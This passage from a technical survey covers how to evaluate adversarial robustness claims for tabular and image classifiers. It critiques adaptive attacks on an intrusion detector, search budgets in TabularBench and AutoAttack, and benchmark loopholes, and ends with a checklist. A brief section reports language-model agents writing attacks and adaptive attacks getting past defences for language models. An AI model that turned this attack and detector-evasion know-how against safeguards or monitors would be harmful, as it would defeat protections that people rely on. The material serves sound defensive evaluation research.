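| The defence works | Changes that fool the undefended model no longer fool this one | The same attack breaks the undefended model, and stronger attacks add little |
| Few records can be flipped within the constraints | The decision rests on a credit history that applicants can't edit | Even unlimited changes to the mutable fields leave the decision alone |
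| The optimiser failed | A smaller loan would have worked, but the search stopped too early | More iterations or restarts break more records |
| The loss was wrong | The attack improved its objective without getting closer to acceptance | The objective rises while the decisions stay the same |
| Invalid outputs counted as correct | The amount would have worked, but the instalment didn't match it | A large share of the outputs break a rule |
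| The model was already poor | It accepts most bad applications anyway | Low accuracy on the attacked class, or very many false alarms |

Several of these can apply at once, and some produce no drop at all. In *TabularBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 models, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran CAA on the loan data with and without the feature constraints. All five undefended networks kept exactly their original accuracy when the attack ignored the constraints, but RLN fell from 68.3% to 0.0% when the attack respected them. The unchanged accuracy came from the scoring rule, because the benchmark replaces any invalid attack output with the original record.

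The malware results in the same benchmark are harder to interpret. The five undefended networks detected between 93% and 99% of the malware before the attack and lost at most two points under CAA. With adversarial training, they lost nothing. Adversarial training can't be the reason for accuracy that the undefended networks also kept, and the actual reason isn't clear. Perhaps few of these files can be disguised within the constraints, as with the IEEE-CIS transactions, where freezing the fields that a fraudster can't edit removed most of the valid flips. Or the search may have been too short. Simonetto and colleagues call the malware models completely robust, but the standard attack ran for only 100 iterations on records with 24,222 features.

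### AMDS, where the attacks ended where they began

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, describe an intrusion detector that combines six classifiers, including decision trees, boosted trees and a neural network. It gives suspicious traffic a score,

$$S(x) = \alpha \hat H(x) + \beta \hat D(x) + \gamma \hat A(x).$$

Ĥ is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is high when that prediction is uncertain. D̂ measures how much the six classifiers disagree. Â is the record's distance from normal training traffic, adjusted for how the features vary together. AMDS scales each signal to between 0 and 1, and their weights add up to 1. It flags a record if the score exceeds a threshold. It also uses Â to estimate the type of attack and select which classifiers to rely on most.

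Olukola and Rahimi built two adaptive attacks that assume full knowledge of this design. They designed both to lower the suspicion score while keeping the record misclassified. The weaker attack starts from benign samples and searches in random directions. The stronger one starts from records already altered by FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, and then approximates the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with three static attacks for comparison.

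| Attack | Undefended ensemble | AMDS | Records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget | 95.5 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 83.4 | 80.5 | 14.0 |
| Weaker adaptive attack | 97.9 | 96.1 | 5.0 |
| Stronger adaptive attack | 95.8 | 94.4 | 3.1 |

Under the adaptive attack, the accuracy of AMDS fell from 96.3% to 94.4%, while the undefended ensemble kept 95.8%. The small drop is therefore not evidence that AMDS helps against an informed attacker. The undefended ensemble did better than AMDS against every attack in the table.

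The adaptive attacks also failed to lower the suspicion score, which was the task that made them adaptive. The reduction was 0.0% for both. The accuracy figures suggest that the attacks had little other effect. The weaker attack left AMDS at 96.1%, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered traffic. The stronger one left it at 94.4%, almost the same as the 94.6% under FGSM, which had supplied that attack's starting points. Those starting points probably explain the 1.7-point gap between the two adaptive attacks. If each figure rests on 1,000 records, the number that Olukola and Rahimi generated for most attacks, chance alone could also produce a gap of that size.

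The static PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget did far more damage, lowering AMDS's accuracy to 80.5%. An adaptive attack with the same budget should have done at least as much. Olukola and Rahimi don't give a budget for the adaptive attacks, so it may have been smaller, though it would be odd to give the better-informed attacker a smaller budget.

The static attacks have a similar problem. Both versions of PGD had a budget of 0.02. If the ℓ2 distance between two records is at most 0.02, no single feature differs by more than 0.02, so the ℓ∞ attack could produce every record that the ℓ2 attack could. Yet the ℓ∞ attack left AMDS at 93.4%. Assuming that the two attacks ran on similar traffic, the ℓ∞ attack missed adversarial examples for about 13% of the records. Weak optimisation therefore seems to have affected the static evaluation as well as the adaptive one.

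Olukola and Rahimi report a success rate of 4.2% for the stronger adaptive attack, but this is the error rate of the undefended ensemble (100 − 95.8). The error rate of AMDS was 5.6%. They also set the detection threshold so that about 10% of clean validation records would trigger it, yet AMDS flagged only 5.0% and 3.1% of the records from the two adaptive attacks, so the detector can't have kept the accuracy high.

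The proposed explanation for the unchanged score is that the attacker's objectives may conflict. To be misclassified, a record probably has to move close to the boundary between two classes, where the ensemble is less certain and its members disagree more. Both effects raise the score. This is plausible, and such a conflict may well protect some detectors.

A conflict should leave traces, however. An attack on the score alone should be able to lower it, and an attack on the classifier alone should be able to cause errors, with the difficulty appearing only when the attack attempts both. Part of the score is certainly easy to lower. If μ is the average of normal traffic and A is the distance before scaling, then moving a record a fraction t of the way towards μ gives

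$$A\big((1-t)x+t\mu\big) = (1-t)\,A(x).$$

Moving 1% of the way cuts the distance by exactly 1%. A tight budget may allow only a tiny move, and the other two signals might rise, but a reduction of 0.0% in both attacks looks more like a search that never started. The objective may be the cause. About 95% of the starting records were correctly classified, so if the attack accepts only steps that keep a record misclassified, it has no acceptable first step on any of those records.

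Olukola and Rahimi warn that they tested only two adaptive variants, that their results don't formally guarantee robustness, and that a more sophisticated attacker might find strategies they didn't explore. The results justify even more caution than that. Both attacks failed against AMDS, most likely because they were weak. AMDS could still be robust, but this test provides almost no evidence that it is.

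A better attack could start from a setting where AMDS improves accuracy. With random noise added to every feature, AMDS kept 83.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for the undefended ensemble. Shifting every feature by a twentieth of its standard deviation reduced AMDS's accuracy to 55.2%, without optimisation or knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack could start with those shifted records and try to lower their suspicion scores. It would also have to enforce the rules of network traffic, because shifting all 77 features this way will often produce records that no real connection could generate.

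### Botnet traffic and the length of the search

A small drop in accuracy can be misleading even when the attack handles the constraints properly, as it was on the CTU botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attacked five undefended networks in their 2024 experiments, and CAPGD didn't change any of their decisions. They then ran CAA with search stages of different lengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

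| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA, 50 search iterations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RLN lost only 3.8 points of accuracy at the default of 100 iterations, but its accuracy fell to 24.1% at 200 iterations and to zero at 1,000. If someone had added a worthless defence to RLN and tested it only at the default, the small drop would have made the defence look successful.

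The results up to 100 iterations gave no sign of this collapse. RLN's accuracy fell only another 1.8 points between 50 and 100 iterations, and an evaluator who extended that trend would have predicted about 90% at 200 iterations. The search probably needs many generations to find changes that satisfy the 360 constraints and also make the model misclassify a record, so it can make progress for a long time before it first succeeds. Plotting the model's average score for the botnet class might have revealed that progress earlier than counting successes did.

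Two other common checks would have missed the problem. RLN's accuracy stayed at 94.0% when Simonetto and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 0.5 to 5, and again when they varied the gradient iterations from 5 to 100, so neither the distance nor the gradient stage was limiting the attack. An evaluator therefore has to increase each part of the attack's budget separately, even the parts that seem least likely to matter.

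The number of new records created in each generation also matters, not just the length of the run. In the earlier study *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) kept MOEVA at 100 generations but doubled the new records in each from 100 to 200. RLN's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 30.3%. With 200 generations of 200 records, it fell to 1.0%. The default search had taken about 103 seconds, so if time grows with the number of records created, this largest search took about seven minutes.

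TabTransformer and STG resisted the attack even at 1,000 iterations, although neither has a defence. STG also kept its full accuracy with a perturbation budget of 5, while TabTransformer fell to 86.5%. The attacker can't change 324 of the 756 features, so the two models may base their decisions mainly on these frozen features. This explanation fits an odd result in *TabularBench*, where both models have the same precision (98.2%) and recall (95.3%), as if they had learned the same simple pattern. To test this explanation, an evaluator could replace the mutable features of botnet records with feasible values from normal traffic. If the models still recognise the botnet, the frozen features decide the outcome and no attack on the mutable ones will succeed. If they don't, MOEVA has been missing adversarial examples.

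### Three adversarially trained models

Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA on networks they had trained on adversarial examples from PGD. Three of these networks show that the size of the drop is not very informative on its own. "Accuracy" here covers only the class an attacker would want to disguise (bad loans or botnet traffic). The last column, B/(n − W), is the share of initially correct records that CAA broke.

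| Model and data | Training | No attack | CAA | Drop | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, loans | Standard | 68.3 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 100% |
| RLN, loans | Adversarial | 69.5 | 63.0 | 6.5 | 9.4% |
| STG, loans | Standard | 66.4 | 53.6 | 12.8 | 19.3% |
| STG, loans | Adversarial | 15.6 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 22.4% |
| RLN, botnet | Standard | 97.8 | 94.0 | 3.8 | 3.9% |
| RLN, botnet | Adversarial | 97.3 | 97.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

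STG on loans has a smaller drop than RLN on loans, but only because its accuracy was already low before the attack. Adversarial training left the model accepting about five in six bad applications, so most borrowers with bad applications don't need an adversarial example to be accepted.

Summary figures such as overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect one of the classes. In *TabularBench*, the overall accuracy of the STG model rose from 64.6% to 78.8% after adversarial training. But about 80% of the loans in the data were repaid, so a model can score highly by accepting nearly every applicant. Adversarially trained TabNet caught no bad loans and still had an overall accuracy of 79.9%.

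STG may be easier to fix than it appears from these figures. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks bad loans above good ones, fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so most of the damage may come from where the cut-off between acceptance and rejection is set. The lender could lower the cut-off to catch more bad loans, but would then have to run the attack again, because the old results wouldn't apply to the new cut-off.

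A model can also appear robust because it rejects too many legitimate inputs. One version of TabNet, which Simonetto and colleagues trained on a mixture of real and synthetic loans, had a robust accuracy of 100% and no drop because it rejected every application. The adversarially trained TabNet on the phishing data is a milder case. Its robust accuracy under CAA was 91.8%, compared with 11.0% for the undefended version, which looks like one of the best results in the benchmark. But on data with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate pages, its precision was only 62.6% and its recall was 99.4%, so it flagged about 59% of the legitimate pages.

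The RLN results on loans are much better evidence for the defence. CAA made the undefended model misclassify every record it had classified correctly, so the attack works on this type of model and data. Adversarial training hardly changed performance without an attack. Recall rose from 68.5% to 69.3% and precision fell from 31.8% to 30.9%. CAA also cut the accuracy of VIME, another adversarially trained loan model, from 65.5% to 10.4%, so adversarial training doesn't disable the attack in general.

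The 2023 study reports slightly different figures for this model. In that study, CAPGD lowered the model's accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.1%, while MOEVA lowered it to 66.2%. Either masked gradients or the constraints could explain the difference between the two attacks, and nobody has established which.

Increasing MOEVA's search fourfold made no further difference, leaving the defended loan model at 66.4% accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the longer search didn't help against the undefended model either, and that model's measured accuracy rose from 0.6% to 7.6%. An attack that keeps its successes shouldn't do worse when it runs for longer, so MOEVA may be discarding some of the adversarial records it finds.

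Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA with the same settings on every model, without adapting it to adversarial training. This matters less than it would for a detector, but the training examples came from PGD, so an attack designed for this model should try the kinds of change that PGD rarely makes. The 63.0% figure is also for a budget of 0.5, which may be too small to let a borrower switch the loan's term or purpose. It is fair to conclude that, at that budget, adversarial training gives this model substantial protection against CAA and the model's true robust accuracy is at most 63.0%.

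**RLN on botnet traffic** has the smallest drop of the three, 0.2 points, which is roughly one record in a test set with about 400 botnet records. But the undefended version lost only 3.8 points under the same attack, so on these figures alone the defence adds 3.1 points. Since the undefended version collapsed under a longer search, the defended one might have too.

The 2023 study provides the missing comparison. With 200 generations of 200 records, MOEVA reduced the undefended RLN's accuracy to 1.0% and left the adversarially trained one at 96.8%. The undefended result shows that the search works on this data and this architecture. The difference of nearly 96 points is therefore far stronger evidence than the drop of 0.2 points, although it covers only one kind of attack.

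The same may not hold on other datasets, as the phishing results show. Adversarially trained RLN had 95.2% accuracy on phishing data with no attack and 83.4% under a short MOEVA run of 50 generations with 50 records each. Its accuracy fell to 56.3% under the default run and 40.3% under a run of 200 generations with 200 records each. An evaluator who stopped at the short run would have reported a drop of about 12 percentage points instead of about 55.

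### From the drop to a conclusion

The order of the following steps matters, because a failure at an early step makes the later results meaningless.

1. **Look at the model without an attack.** Report its accuracy on the attacked class and its false alarms on the other class, and compare both with a model that always gives the same answer. If the defended model is little better than that, conclude that the defence has damaged the model, and stop.

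2. **Sort the outcomes.** Count the records that were wrong from the start, broken, invalid at the end, and feasible but still correctly classified. If many are invalid, the attack hasn't tested the model on them. Fix the repair step or the penalties and run it again.

3. **Attack the undefended model with the same settings.** If it falls and the defended model doesn't, go to step 5. If both hold, give the defence no credit yet.

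4. **Find out whether the records can be flipped at all.** Try large feasible changes to the mutable fields, or an exhaustive search on a sample where that is practical. If nothing within the budget can flip them, conclude that the constraints or the original model protect these records. If something can, the attack is too weak.

5. **Check that the attack moved.** Compare its results with its own starting points and with every static attack under the same budget. If its objective hardly changed, the optimiser failed. If the objective improved but the decisions didn't change, rewrite the loss. For a detector, attack the suspicion score and the classifier separately before blaming a conflict between them.

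6. **Increase each budget separately.** Raise the number of gradient steps, restarts, search generations and records per generation, and run the undefended model alongside. Continue until the defended model's accuracy stops falling at settings that clearly break the undefended one.

7. **Aim at the defence.** Use what the earlier steps revealed to design an attack for this particular model, and add every record that it breaks to the total. If the only attacks so far are general-purpose ones such as CAA, say so in the conclusion.

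8. **State the result as a bound.** If the lender's model passes all these checks, its evaluator can write: "Within this budget and these constraints, our attacks reduced accuracy on these 1,000 applications from 70.0% to 66.5%, so robust accuracy on them is at most 66.5%. The same attacks reduced the undefended model to 5%." For future applications of the same kind, sampling error adds about three points either way to the measured 66.5%. The evaluator can call an individual application robust only if a proof or an exhaustive search has ruled out every feasible change.

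## What standard attack suites and automated agents can replace

Building a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and the result depends on how hard the expert tries. A standard suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, which makes results comparable and stops designers from testing their own defence with a badly tuned attack. But a fixed suite doesn't adapt to the defence, so a defence that survives it may still fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

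### AutoAttack

The best-known suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced for image classifiers in 2020. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- **APGD-CE** is Auto-PGD, the self-tuning gradient attack, with cross-entropy as its loss.
- **APGD-DLR** is the same attack with a loss that uses the class scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
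- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack** is a random search that needs only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 iterations per run, and the user has nothing to tune.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". In its basic form, for an image of class y,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

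where zᵢ is the score of class i, and the bottom line is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the model's decisions nor this loss, but it can round the gradient of cross-entropy down to zero.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four defences on CIFAR-10, with ε at about 0.031. One defence shapes the model's decision boundaries (level sets), another keeps only the largest values in each layer (k-winners-take-all), and a third regularises the model's gradients.

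| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |

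APGD-CE, FAB and Square Attack each fail badly on at least one of these defences, but another attack makes up for it every time.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the suite came within 0.03 points of the designers' result, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD. The suite used no knowledge of any defence, so many of the inflated figures came from poor optimisation and could have been avoided without a purpose-built attack.

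The suite doesn't carry over directly to a loan model. The targeted DLR loss uses the fourth-highest class score, but a model that only accepts or rejects has just two classes. The four attacks also don't enforce feature constraints.

### Defences outside the suite's assumptions

To enter *RobustBench*, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, a classifier has to meet three conditions:

- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** Otherwise the gradient attacks fail, and techniques such as BPDA are hard to standardise.
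- **It gives the same answer every time.** Randomness makes gradients noisy, and the same image may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
- **It runs no optimisation when it classifies an input.** Some defences adjust the input or the model at test time, and computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks defences against several kinds of attack, keeps the same conditions. On tabular data, the first condition would exclude every random forest and boosted tree, including many of the models that banks use.

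AutoAttack has a version for random defences. It averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make them fail. This version lowered the reported robustness in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests, in seven of them by more than 10 points. *RobustBench* still excludes random defences because averaging the gradient is not always enough.

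The suite doesn't cover detectors either, because attacking them requires a different objective. Five of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were detectors.

*RobustBench* adds a warning flag to a model it has admitted if Square Attack lowers the model's robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this rule. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once cut that model's robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

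The same rule would be much less useful for the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs an evolutionary search after its gradient stage. In eight of ten results for undefended networks on phishing, loan and patient data, the search lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Constraints often stop the gradient stage even when the model's gradients are sound, so the rule would flag most models.

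### TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the closest tabular counterpart to *RobustBench*. It uses CAA as the common attack on five datasets:

| Data | Task | Records | Features | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | Predict unpaid loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | Detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
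| URL | Detect phishing pages | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

Its models combine five network architectures, standard or adversarial training, and six ways of adding artificial records to the training data, or none.

On the loan data, the correlation between accuracy without an attack and robustness was only 0.15 under standard training, but 0.76 under adversarial training. A lender who picks the most accurate network produced by standard training therefore learns almost nothing about how it will behave under attack.

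In 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, at least one method of adding artificial records made the adversarially trained model more robust. Cutmix, the simplest method, was best most often, in seven of the 20. It takes two records of the same class and swaps a random half of their features. On the phishing data, TabNet kept more than 40% accuracy at a budget of ε = 5 when trained adversarially with added records, but its accuracy fell to zero with adversarial training alone.

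Simonetto and colleagues tested no detectors, input processing or randomised models. They argue that every defence other than adversarial training has proved ineffective against an informed attacker. That is a fair summary of the record on images, though it doesn't rule out that an untried defence could work. The narrow scope does suit a fixed attack such as CAA, because adversarial training adds no component that the attack would have to get round.

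### AURORA

Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, can also test tree-based models. Four of its five attacks are black-box: Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) and A2PM, which was designed for tabular data. The fifth, Carlini & Wagner, needs gradients, so Silva and colleagues left it out when they tested a boosted-tree model on network traffic.

AURORA builds a constrained attack mostly by running an ordinary attack and then repairing the output. It rounds whole-number fields and sets the largest column of each one-hot code to 1 and the others to 0. It doesn't check relations between fields, so it would accept a UDP connection that ends in a TCP reset. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies to future work.

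The tool then reduces an attack's success rate if its records lie too far from the originals. The distance d combines the change in the scaled numeric fields with the number of one-hot columns that differ. The threshold T is twice the number of categorical fields plus the typical (median) sizes of the numeric ones. With x as the amount by which d exceeds T, the success rate is multiplied by

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & x=0\\[2pt] 1-0.9\,x/T & 0<x\le T\\[2pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(x-T/2)} & x>T.\end{cases}$$

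For the unconstrained HopSkipJump attack, d was 147.22 and T was 4.03, so w was about 0.0014.

The threshold is too high to serve as a perturbation budget. Four of its 4.03 units came from the model's two categorical fields, so an attack could replace both the protocol and the connection state and still count in full. The extra penalty for impossible categories applies only beyond the threshold, so small but impossible changes can also avoid this penalty.

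Another problem with AURORA's standard score is that it averages over all the attacks, so adding an attack that fails can make a model look safer. Silva and colleagues report a score of 65 for the constrained attacks, which the tool labels "robust". That score includes ZOO, which failed on every record, probably because a tree's output rarely responds to tiny changes in its input. Without ZOO, their formula gives about 54, or "moderately robust".

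Their worst-case score of 13 avoids this by using only the most effective attack for each measure. AutoAttack and CAA are even stricter because they count a record as broken if any of their attacks breaks it.

### What a leaderboard built on one attack rewards

A model can rise on a leaderboard because it is robust or because the leaderboard's attack works badly on it, and the second is easy to arrange. If FAB and Square Attack do poorly on an adversarially trained image model, adding a rounding step that hides the model's gradient improves its AutoAttack score without making it harder to fool.

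Something similar has happened near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. Designers add MeanSparse to a trained network, where it replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations and their gradients. The table compares the robust accuracy of three networks with and without MeanSparse, and of a fourth network with a neural ODE block, a layer defined by a differential equation. The third row comes from a second RobustBench leaderboard.

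| Addition and original network | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Under AutoAttack, all four additions appear to help. The stronger attacks on MeanSparse used only Auto-PGD with BPDA, and the stronger attack on the neural ODE reused adversarial images from the original network. Each attack removed the entire gain. The original networks were tested against fewer attacks, so the lower final figures don't prove that the additions did harm. The new figures in the first and third rows moved MeanSparse out of first place. The warning flag was not raised for any of the MeanSparse models, so checking it can't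 replace examining how the defence works.

On tabular data, the length of the search can have the same effect. The undefended RLN network did well on botnet traffic at CAA's default setting but collapsed under a longer search, so a leaderboard that used the default would rank it higher because attacks on it take longer to succeed.

### Searching for an attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. But they used only known techniques, so it remains open whether a program could choose among them.

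Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program. It works in three stages:

1. It makes a copy of the defended network and tries removing layers or replacing their gradients, as in BPDA. It keeps the version that gives the best attack on the real network.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination remains.
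3. It sets aside the images that this attack breaks and searches for another attack on the rest, up to three in all.

The program was compared with AutoAttack on 24 image defences. Against ten of them, it found adversarial examples for a further 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. For five leading adversarially trained models, the results differed by no more than 0.08 points.

Three of the defences also had strong attacks made by hand. The table gives the robust accuracy that remained.

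| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of Stutz and colleagues | 77.64 | 39.54 | 31.6 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Detector of Hu and colleagues | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

With eight attacks instead of three, the search lowered the first figure to 26.87%, beating the experts' result. In the second row, Yao and colleagues had removed the method used in the handmade attack, and the program found another that worked nearly as well.

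The result can depend heavily on computing time. On the k-winners-take-all model at a smaller perturbation budget, the standard search left 63.56% accuracy, only slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. Allowing 30 seconds per image for each attack reduced accuracy to 17.70%. The search and the final attack together took about 64 hours. An evaluator who stopped at the standard setting would have reported more than three times as much accuracy under attack.

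Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their list of components is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a narrower search that builds suites from AutoAttack's parts. For loans, Yao's list would also need repair steps, masks for frozen fields and an evolutionary search.

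### Language-model agents as attackers

An agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 used researchers' original code and 24 were simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy by more than half.

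The agent had to run the model as a function, make that function differentiable, take one gradient step and then extend this to a full iterative attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, but only six or nine in their original code (the paper gives both figures). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 simplified defences and 11 original ones.

Most of the difficulty was in the software. Of the 40 original defences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break, it could not run the model in the required form for 20. It failed on another nine when making the function differentiable, nine at the single gradient step and two at the last stage. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, so all 11 successes came from the other 35. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some adversarially trained models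 really do keep more than half of their accuracy under attack.

These figures describe models from early 2025. Agents that handle old code better should overcome many of those failures, and more recent results with language models support this expectation. According to *Claudini* (2026), Claude agents designed white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining known ideas. This also supports Yao and colleagues' view that much of an adaptive attack consists of reusable parts.

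People still have an advantage in some tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks got past 12 defences for language models, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the static attack succeeded in none.

An automated attack can also fail without revealing much about the defence. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for language-model agents, tried an automated attack tool and found that the tool did little better than the original attacks. The paper therefore left it out of the main adaptive tests and said that testing this setting properly would need other attacks. It was right not to count the tool's failure as a success for the defence, a mistake that earlier evaluations made with static attacks.

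### The minimum and the remaining work

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, and CAA can serve the same purpose for neural networks on tabular data. If either attack breaks a defence within the stated threat model, the evaluator can reject the robustness claim without designing a new attack. If the defence survives, its accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

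That bound is likely to be tighter for some defences than for others. For adversarially trained image models with no added components, AutoAttack does nearly as well as a much wider search. CAA's default settings are less reliable on tabular data, so the evaluator should lengthen the search before comparing models.

Testing a defence still requires a purpose-built attack if the defence adds a detector, processes its inputs, uses randomness or computes extra columns. For example, CAA's objective does not include a detector's suspicion score, so someone has to add it. An agent may be able to do this, and it can try more losses and settings than a person would.

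The evaluator still has to write the threat model and the program that checks the agent's results. For images, that program only has to measure the distance between the original and altered images and run the model on the altered one. For loans, it also has to check every feature constraint and every limit on what the applicant can edit. If the program leaves out a rule, the agent will tend to find applications that break it, and the program will count them as successful attacks even though nobody could submit them.

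## Judging a published evaluation in tabular data and other fields

Most papers that introduce tabular attacks do not test them against a defence. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues examined 53 such papers. Thirty-four tested no defence, although 15 of those mentioned defences, often as future work. Of the rest, 15 tested one defence and 4 tested several.

At most 19 of the 53 papers can therefore contain an adaptive attack. The true number is probably much lower, because the review counts any test against a defence, whether or not the attack was adapted to it. Adversarial training appeared in 18 papers, and only one paper tested its attack on a detector. The review left out papers that mainly propose defences, so the counts describe only how attack designers test.

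### What the paper has to report

An evaluation described as "adaptive" may not include an attack designed for the defence being tested. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that distorts the scores an attacker sees. Its adaptive test runs two existing attacks and reports the result of the more successful one. One attack averages over a defence's randomness, but this defence shifts the scores consistently in one direction, which, according to the paper, averaging can't remove. The other attack is more relevant because it looks for patterns in a defence's responses. An attack designed for this defence would try to estimate the shift and subtract it.

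Before accepting that a test was adaptive, a reader should look for eight things:

1. The attacker's knowledge. Does the attacker know that the defence exists, how it works and where its thresholds lie?
2. The constraints, and who controls each field. The paper should give the rules themselves and a reason for treating each field as mutable, fixed or computed. In the review, 44 papers dealt with feasibility in some way, but only 13 covered fixed fields, types and ranges, and relations between fields.
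3. An objective aimed at the defence. The paper should state what the attack maximises, and the defence should appear in it.
4. Failed attempts. If a paper reports a single attack that failed, readers can't tell whether anyone tried a second.
5. Both budgets. The perturbation budget should apply to the record after any repair, and the search budget should be the same for the defended and undefended models.
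6. Evidence that the attack was strong, such as success against the undefended model and longer searches that find nothing more.
7. Scores that suit rare classes.
8. Code for the attack, the defence and the constraint checker. Only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review have public code. (The review's discussion section says that 21 do not, but its own tables list 21 that do.)

A paper that breaks a defence has less to prove than one that proposes a defence. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with a model's training data, and states that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use. The attack still got past existing defences, and some defended models did worse than an unprotected one. This is stronger evidence against the defences than the same result from an attacker who knew them.

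Even a successful attack needs realistic constraints and budgets. Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every field, and they acknowledge that their largest budget may be unrealistic for some network features. They recommend that future tests enforce the constraints and run the full Constrained Adaptive Attack for comparison.

### Scores for rare classes

Atif and Ali (2026) give an example of a misleading score in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*. They trained XGBoost and RoBERTa, a language model that reads each record as text, on traffic from one network and tested them on another. RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was moderate, but the model flagged 78% of the normal traffic, which made it barely better than chance.

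Half of their test records were attacks. On such data, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67.$$

That detector would look perfectly robust, like the loan model that rejected every application, so a robustness paper has to report false alarms as well. When Atif and Ali altered the attack traffic to evade detection, RoBERTa's F1 score was about 17 points higher than XGBoost's at medium attack strength. Both models flagged less than 1% of normal traffic, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain the difference.

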